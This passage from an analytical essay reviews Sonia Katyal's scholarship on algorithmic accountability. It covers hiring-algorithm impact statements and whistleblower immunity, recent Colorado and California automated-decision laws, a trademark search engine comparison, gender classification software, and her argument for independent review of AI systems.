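An impact statement would require the company to make this comparison. Suppose the company tests a version of the program that ignores employment gaps. This version passes 52 of every 100 men and 46 of every 100 women, but is slightly worse at predicting who will stay for two years. The company would have to record both versions and defend its choice. If managers sold the original version anyway and filed the statement away, an engineer could give the statement, the code and the test results to an employment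 lawyer or a state civil rights agency without being liable under trade secret law.

The second and third remedies therefore depend on each other. The statement creates evidence, and the immunity lets an engineer take it outside the company. But the engineer can't simply send it to the rejected women, who won't know what happened unless the lawyer or agency acts. The company can also still fire the engineer despite the immunity. Title VII separately bans retaliation, but an engineer at a software supplier might have to argue that the ban covers complaints about a customer's hiring.

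### Compliance on paper

Katyal explained the proposal to a general audience in an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), apparently in early 2021. By then she was less hopeful about companies. She recalled being fairly optimistic when she started the article in about 2015 or 2016, but said the spread of disinformation around the 2016 election had made it "a really open question" how much self-regulation to expect. She now spoke of *requiring* companies to write impact statements. She compared the internal checks she wanted to the compliance departments that followed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, though she mistakenly placed that 2002 law after the 2008 financial crisis. She called the whistleblower exception "a potential glimmer of light".

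In the article, Katyal hopes for greater "endogeneity" in civil rights enforcement, meaning that some of it would come from inside the organisations the law governs. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law at Berkeley, had used the same word to warn that employers were helping to define the law meant to restrain them. In *Working Law* (2016), she argued that vague civil rights statutes left employers to decide what compliance looked like. They created antidiscrimination policies, grievance procedures and diversity offices, and judges gradually accepted these as signs of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked.

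An impact statement could easily have the same problem. A company might produce a long document every year, change nothing, and later offer the document in court as proof of good faith. Katyal responds to this risk by demanding a substantive commitment to fairness, but a company can also put that commitment in writing without acting on it. The whistleblower in her proposal is a better check on a company that hides bad results than on one that never looked hard for them, since a shallow assessment may be legal.

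Since 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of certain automated hiring tools and publish a summary. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The others didn't necessarily break the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools. But the result shows how little a disclosure rule achieves when companies have that discretion.

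Insiders may also fail to see the bias. Katyal quotes Matthew Carroll, who runs a data company, as saying that the average engineer "is not thinking about bias" when designing a neural network. Bias is especially hard to see in hiring because an employer rarely learns how well a rejected applicant would have done. The impact statement addresses this by making someone look for bias. That works for pass rates, which are easy to count, but less well for identifying applicants who were wrongly rejected.

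Finally, a company can predict a disparity and go ahead anyway. Racial impact statements for criminal laws are generally for information only. But Katyal's list has more force than it seems to, because the search for less discriminatory alternatives matches the last stage of a disparate impact case under Title VII. If the company in the example records that it rejected the version with the smaller gap, it gives a plaintiff some of the evidence for a claim. Its lawyers may therefore advise it to write as little as possible. A voluntary statement is likely to be weakest where the problem is worst, so the proposal needs a legal duty with outside review.

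### What legislators did next

Colorado came close to creating such a duty. Its 2024 AI law required impact assessments and reasonable care. The state never implemented the law (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). A replacement act repeals and reenacts those provisions with new requirements (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The governor signed it on 14 May 2026. The new act omits the impact assessments, the risk-management programmes and the duty of reasonable care, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026).

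The replacement focuses on the person affected. A company must give notice before using the technology in important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026) reports that the company then has 30 days after an adverse outcome to explain the decision in plain language and tell the person how to request human review. Banks will have to show customers all the data their AI used to deny a loan, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). Individuals can't sue under the act. The attorney general enforces it, and until 2030 companies get 60 days to fix most violations.

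The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The attorney general's office has said it will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, criticises this promise because it doesn't bind future enforcement. The Chamber wants at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear.

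California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. The state's privacy regulations also require covered businesses to carry out risk assessments when they use automated technology for significant decisions, and the state privacy agency can demand to see them. These assessments are closer to Katyal's impact statement, although they focus mainly on privacy.

Whistleblower protection in AI has grown mostly around catastrophic risks rather than bias. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of companies that build the most powerful models when they report such risks, for example an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It does little for an engineer who suspects that a hiring program is biased. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, who had also backed the 2016 trade secret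 immunity, introduced a broader federal bill that would protect people from retaliation for reporting violations of federal law involving AI.

In April 2025, however, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. Title VII still allows private claims, so an engineer with evidence of unequal pass rates may now have more success going to a private lawyer or a state agency than to a federal official.

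Katyal's assumption that legislators were reluctant to act has therefore held up only in part. They have since acted, but Colorado abandoned the part closest to her proposal before it could be tried. It kept a requirement to give rejected applicants an explanation, which her three remedies don't guarantee. A woman may be able to use that explanation to correct a false employment date, but she won't learn from it that the program passes twice as many men, the kind of pattern an impact assessment could have found.

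## Later work on courts, gender classification and trademark search

After her 2019 proposal for company accountability, Katyal tested software that helps businesses check whether a brand name is free to register. She ran the experiment with Aniket Kesari, a social scientist at Berkeley who was also studying law at Yale. Her later articles returned to civil rights, with one on software that assigns people a gender and another on what courts could teach the designers of AI.

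### Testing trademark search engines

Economists usually justify trademarks by the effort they save shoppers, who can look for a familiar name instead of investigating every product. Katyal and Kesari (2020), in *Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence, and the Role of the Private Sector*, point out that businesses have search costs too. Section 2(d) of the federal Trademark Act bars registration of a mark that is confusingly similar to an earlier one. An applicant who missed a conflict could lose the filing fee (at the time, $225 to $275 for each class of goods) and the work put into the name. The government's records covered more than eight million marks, too many to check by hand.

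Katyal and Kesari compared four private search engines with TESS, a free public one that the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office launched in 2000. TESS left users to spot conflicts themselves. Among the private engines, Corsearch specialised in marks that sound alike, and Markify had based its algorithm on more than 8,000 official rulings that two marks were confusingly similar. Trademarkia offered a free search that seemed to rely heavily on the office's own records. TrademarkNow combined machine learning with a model of trademark law. Katyal and Kesari disclose that Markify paid for the study and say that they had complete freedom over its design and results.

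The hardest part was choosing which names to search for. Katyal and Kesari collected marks that the office had recently rejected under section 2(d), such as "SERIES 1". The office had rejected each one because of at least one earlier mark, and they call these earlier marks "killer marks". They didn't use registered marks, which would have been an easy test, because applicants seldom search for a name they know is taken. They also didn't create conflicts by swapping letters in existing marks, because businesses don't invent names that way. They used a script to enter 115 rejected names into the engines and save the results, so that they could count how often the killer marks turned up.

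They used two main measures. Recall is the share of all killer marks that an engine found, and precision is the share of its results that were killer marks. If a name has two killer marks and an engine returns 50 results that include one of them, its recall is 50% and its precision is 2%. Lawyers care most about recall, since a single missed mark can defeat an application, but low precision means they have more to read.

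| Search engine | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| TrademarkNow | 69.1% | 6.3% |
| Markify | 61.0% | 0.7% |
| Corsearch | 37.0% | 2.8% |
| TESS | 14.6% | 0.7% |
| Trademarkia | 10.6% | 4.9% |

TrademarkNow did best on both measures. Markify found nearly as many killer marks, but returned about 27,000 results in total, while TrademarkNow returned about 3,000. Both engines tended to rank the killer mark fairly high, which reduces the burden of low precision. Users could probably stop after 50 results for a name, compared with about 100 on Corsearch or Trademarkia.

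Katyal and Kesari write that every private engine had higher recall than TESS, but their table puts Trademarkia below it. They report that Trademarkia returned about 8,000 results with 4.9% precision, which would mean roughly 390 correct hits. That is about twice as many as TrademarkNow had, although TrademarkNow found a far larger share of the killer marks. Repeated listings of the same mark might account for this, but they don't explain it. It is safer to conclude that three of the four private engines had higher recall than TESS. Most engines did about as well as TESS on an easier test, which was whether they found at least one killer mark for a name, and most failed it more often than they passed.

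The experiment was also limited by its small sample, which covered names but not logos. Some engines may have trained on the same rejections, which would have inflated their scores. Because the office had rejected every name in the sample, the experiment couldn't measure how often an engine would deter an applicant whose mark the office would have accepted. That mistake could hurt a small business that gives up a good name.

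Katyal and Kesari ran the study's searches in 2019 and 2020 and warned that the results could change considerably as the search engines changed. The office retired TESS in 2023, so the table does not show which service is best now.

The study's method has lasted better than its numerical results. Katyal and Kesari compared closed systems without seeing any source code, a useful corrective to Katyal's earlier emphasis on getting access to it. But they could do so only because the trademark office had published its rejections and the reasons for them, which they could check the systems' results against. Outsiders testing a hiring program have no comparable record.

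Katyal and Kesari also predicted a feedback loop in which search engines learn from the office's decisions, applicants choose names the engines rate as safe, and the office adjusts its methods to the changed mix of applications. They thought this could improve the quality of trademarks by gradually removing the easy cases. But they cited a warning from the legal scholar Dev Gangjee that reliance on similarity scores could leave out the reactions of real consumers, whose confusion the law is supposed to prevent. The experiment did not test either prediction.

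### Software that assigns gender

It makes sense to judge a trademark search engine against examiners' refusals because those are official decisions. Gender classification has no comparable outside authority, because people know their own gender. In 2021 Katyal and Jessica Jung, an independent scholar, published *The Gender Panopticon*, an article about systems that assign people a gender anyway. They argue that surveillance technology that recognised only two genders was spreading just as the law was starting to recognise more. They discuss airport body scanners, facial recognition and the filtering of social media posts, and argue that such systems erase transgender and nonbinary people from view.

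At American airports at the time, for example, an officer chose "male" or "female" before each body scan, and the machine flagged anything that didn't fit the expected body shape, so a trans woman could face a search whichever option the officer chose.

*Fairness Through Feedback* (Quaresmini and Zanotti, 2025) describes how facial analysis software usually assigns gender. The program finds the face in a picture, crops it, and corrects for size, angle and lighting. It then extracts features, such as the positions of key points on the face or the texture of the image. Finally, a classifier trained on labelled photographs assigns the face to one of two categories, usually "male" or "female". Hairstyle and make-up can influence the result, even in systems meant to analyse only the face.

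Quaresmini and Zanotti cite a 2019 test of services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft that used photographs sorted by hashtag. On average, the services correctly classified the gender of 98.3% of the women and 97.6% of the men, but only 87.3% of the trans women and 70.5% of the trans men. They misclassified every nonbinary person because they had no label for them. A 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru also found differences by skin color, with error rates reaching 34.7% for dark-skinned women, compared with 0.8% for light-skinned men. Current systems may well be more accurate, but any that still have only two labels will misclassify nonbinary people.

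Katyal and Jung look to both law and design for remedies, with gender self-determination as one of the aims. Their paper's subtitle refers to design justice, a movement associated with the scholar Sasha Costanza-Chock. Its supporters ask who benefits from a design and who is burdened by it, and they want the people affected to have a real part in the decisions. For gender, that suggests letting people describe themselves, or leaving gender out when the task doesn't require it. For example, it isn't obvious why a body scanner needs gender information to find weapons.

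Quaresmini and Zanotti propose, more specifically, letting users correct the label. They compare this to ordinary conversation, where a person can correct a stranger who gets their gender wrong. This could work on a website that shows users what it has inferred about them. It would do little for people labelled by a surveillance camera or an advertising system, because they never see the label.

Removing gender from every system would make it harder to find out whether a system treats women worse than men. Dong and Wang (2026) address this problem in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, citing Katyal and Jung on how gender prediction adds to the power of governments and companies. They agree with critics that all gender prediction is illegitimate, by which they mean that it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender.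 But they treat validity, or whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to, as a separate question.

Their defence covers only imputation, filling in missing data with estimates to describe groups. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 CVs with names but no record of gender. A recruiter who discriminates when screening these CVs is reacting to the gender a name suggests, whether or not the applicant is that gender. The auditor could estimate how likely recruiters are to read each name as a woman's, then use those probabilities to compare pass rates without labelling any applicant. If CVs with feminine-sounding names do much worse, the auditor has found evidence of discrimination, even though some of the guesses about individuals are wrong.

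Dong and Wang borrow a distinction from the writer Julia Serano between traditional sexism, which targets women and femininity, and oppositional sexism, which targets people who depart from gender norms. Imputation can measure the first but is poorly suited to measuring the second, so the audit of names would reveal almost nothing about how trans or nonbinary applicants fare.

Dong and Wang therefore set strict conditions. An auditor should impute gender only when there is no reasonable alternative, such as self-reported data. The category should be narrow, for example "the gender a recruiter would perceive from this name", and the auditor should draw conclusions only about groups. Even then, they consider the practice illegitimate and say its benefits have to justify the harm. The least troubling of their three case studies is an audit of AI-generated pictures, because there is no real person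 to misgender, while guessing the gender of film actors from their faces is much harder to defend.

In 2013 the U.S. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used estimates of borrowers' race, based on surnames and addresses, to look for disparities in car loans. Companies attacked the estimates as statistically invalid. Dong and Wang take this as a warning that rejecting all imputation could help those who want weaker enforcement.

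The dispute also shows a tension in Katyal's own work. Her 2019 impact statement would have companies study effects by sex and sexual orientation, among other traits. Many companies don't hold that information, and *The Gender Panopticon* gives strong reasons not to let software guess it. Dong and Wang offer a workable compromise for measuring gaps between men and women. For the people Katyal and Jung were most concerned about, voluntary self-reporting seems better, although those most worried about discrimination may be the least willing to answer.

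### Footnote four and the case for independent review

Katyal's next essay, *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), is about who should check such systems. It starts from *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), in which the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on shipping skimmed milk with added vegetable fat, reasoning that judges should generally defer to legislatures on economic matters. In the opinion's fourth footnote, Justice Harlan Stone suggested an exception for laws that burden "discrete and insular minorities". Courts may need to look more closely at these laws because prejudice may stop such minorities from protecting themselves through ordinary politics.

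The constitutional scholar John Hart Ely developed the footnote into a theory in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). He argued that unelected judges should be able to overturn laws made by elected representatives when the political process has broken down. This can happen when those in power keep others from voting them out, or when everyone has a vote but the majority's representatives ignore a minority out of hostility or prejudice. In the second case, judges have to make sure that the minority's interests count, an idea Ely called virtual representation. Critics have objected that the theory focuses too much on procedure and too little on which rights deserve protection, and Katyal agrees.

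In Katyal's view, AI recreates the danger that Stone and Ely described. Minorities may be missing from the data used to train a program, or the data may record past discrimination against them, and the program then helps to decide what happens to them. She blames three trends for making this worse:

- Through privatisation, contractors take over government decisions and can use trade secrecy to resist review.
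- Prediction treats past decisions as a guide to what should happen next, which can freeze existing inequality in place.
- Automation makes decisions cheaper, but often leaves people without notice, reasons or a way to object.

Katyal's fullest example of a successful challenge comes from Houston, where the public school district rated teachers with a program from the software company SAS. The program estimated how much each teacher had affected students' test scores, and SAS kept its workings secret. Teachers sued, and experts with access to the source code concluded that the teachers could not "meaningfully verify" their scores. In 2017 a federal court let the due process claim go forward. It wrote that if a public agency uses a secret formula to decide who keeps a job, and this denies employees fair procedure, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy". The case settled a few months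 later. Katyal argues that the injustice would never have come to light if the teachers hadn't been able to go to court.

The case supports judicial review of government software but gives weaker support to the analogy with Ely. The court acted because a public employer owed its teachers fair procedure, and it rejected their equal protection claim. The teachers also were not a minority shut out of politics. In another of Katyal's examples, the Medicaid funding of a West Virginia woman with severe developmental disabilities fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor began using a secret algorithm. The court sided with her because the state's process gave her no individual explanation, so it too could decide the case without a theory about minorities and majorities.

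The analogy is even weaker for private companies. Ely's theory answers the objection that judges who strike down a law are overriding the voters. Nobody elected the company that sells a hiring program, so a legislature can regulate it without such a theory. If legislators fail to do so because the people affected have little political power, Ely's argument is a reason to distrust the legislature, but it doesn't give courts authority over the company.

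"Representation" also means different things in a legislature and in a database. A minority gains power when it holds more seats, but having more entries in a database may only mean that it is watched more closely. Katyal's example is a screening tool for child welfare cases in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Black families were more likely to be reported over small matters, such as a missed doctor's appointment, and so were likely to be over-represented in the data. More records about them would not have given them any say in how the county used the tool.

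One sound principle remains, which is that the people who check a system should be independent of those who run it. Where a lawsuit isn't possible, Katyal proposes that independent, "quasi-judicial" bodies check the system. She doesn't say who would appoint them or what they could order a company to do. Those are the difficult questions, though leaving them out is understandable in a short essay. Her European model doesn't help much. As in the 2019 article, she relies on the data "controller" in EU privacy law. This time she compares the controller to a judge, although it would normally be judging its own conduct.

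### Five principles for reform, and later projects

Katyal took up design and regulation more generally in a foreword to an issue of the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*. The title of Katyal (2022), in *Lex Reformatica*, plays on "Lex Informatica", a 1998 article in which Joel Reidenberg argued that the design of technology can set rules for people much as law does. Katyal asks who won and who lost when those rules developed with little legal restraint. She draws five principles from the articles in the issue:

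1. Reform should reach the underlying infrastructure of inequality, such as the history of segregation that shapes training data.
2. Reformers should recognise that too little regulation can damage privacy, due process and equality.
3. They should treat design choices as a subject for reform, with attention to design justice.
4. They should examine how public regulation and companies' own rules affect each other.
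5. They should try to prevent harm in advance instead of relying on remedies afterwards.

The fifth principle addresses a recurring problem in Katyal's work on hiring. In the same issue, Ifeoma Ajunwa writes about automated video interviews. Under traditional law, candidates must know that someone has violated their rights before they can seek protection. Rules that apply when a company designs the system don't depend on candidates discovering a violation.

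Katyal takes the principles from themes in other scholars' work and doesn't develop them into a detailed programme. But they show a change of emphasis since 2019, when she put more weight on what companies could do themselves. She has since warned that a private compliance system can satisfy the law and still help a company get around civil rights principles.

In 2024 Berkeley Law listed three more of her papers as forthcoming, without naming journals: *Disgenerative AI: At Play in the Fields of Artifice and Imagination*, *The Commercial Counterpublic*, and *Indigenous Misdescription* (with Angela Riley and Rachel Lim). The titles suggest a continued interest in generative AI, commercial speech and Indigenous rights. Katyal's work on AI described here concerns discrimination, secrecy, fair procedure and intellectual property, and does not show whether she has a view on catastrophic risks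 from AI.
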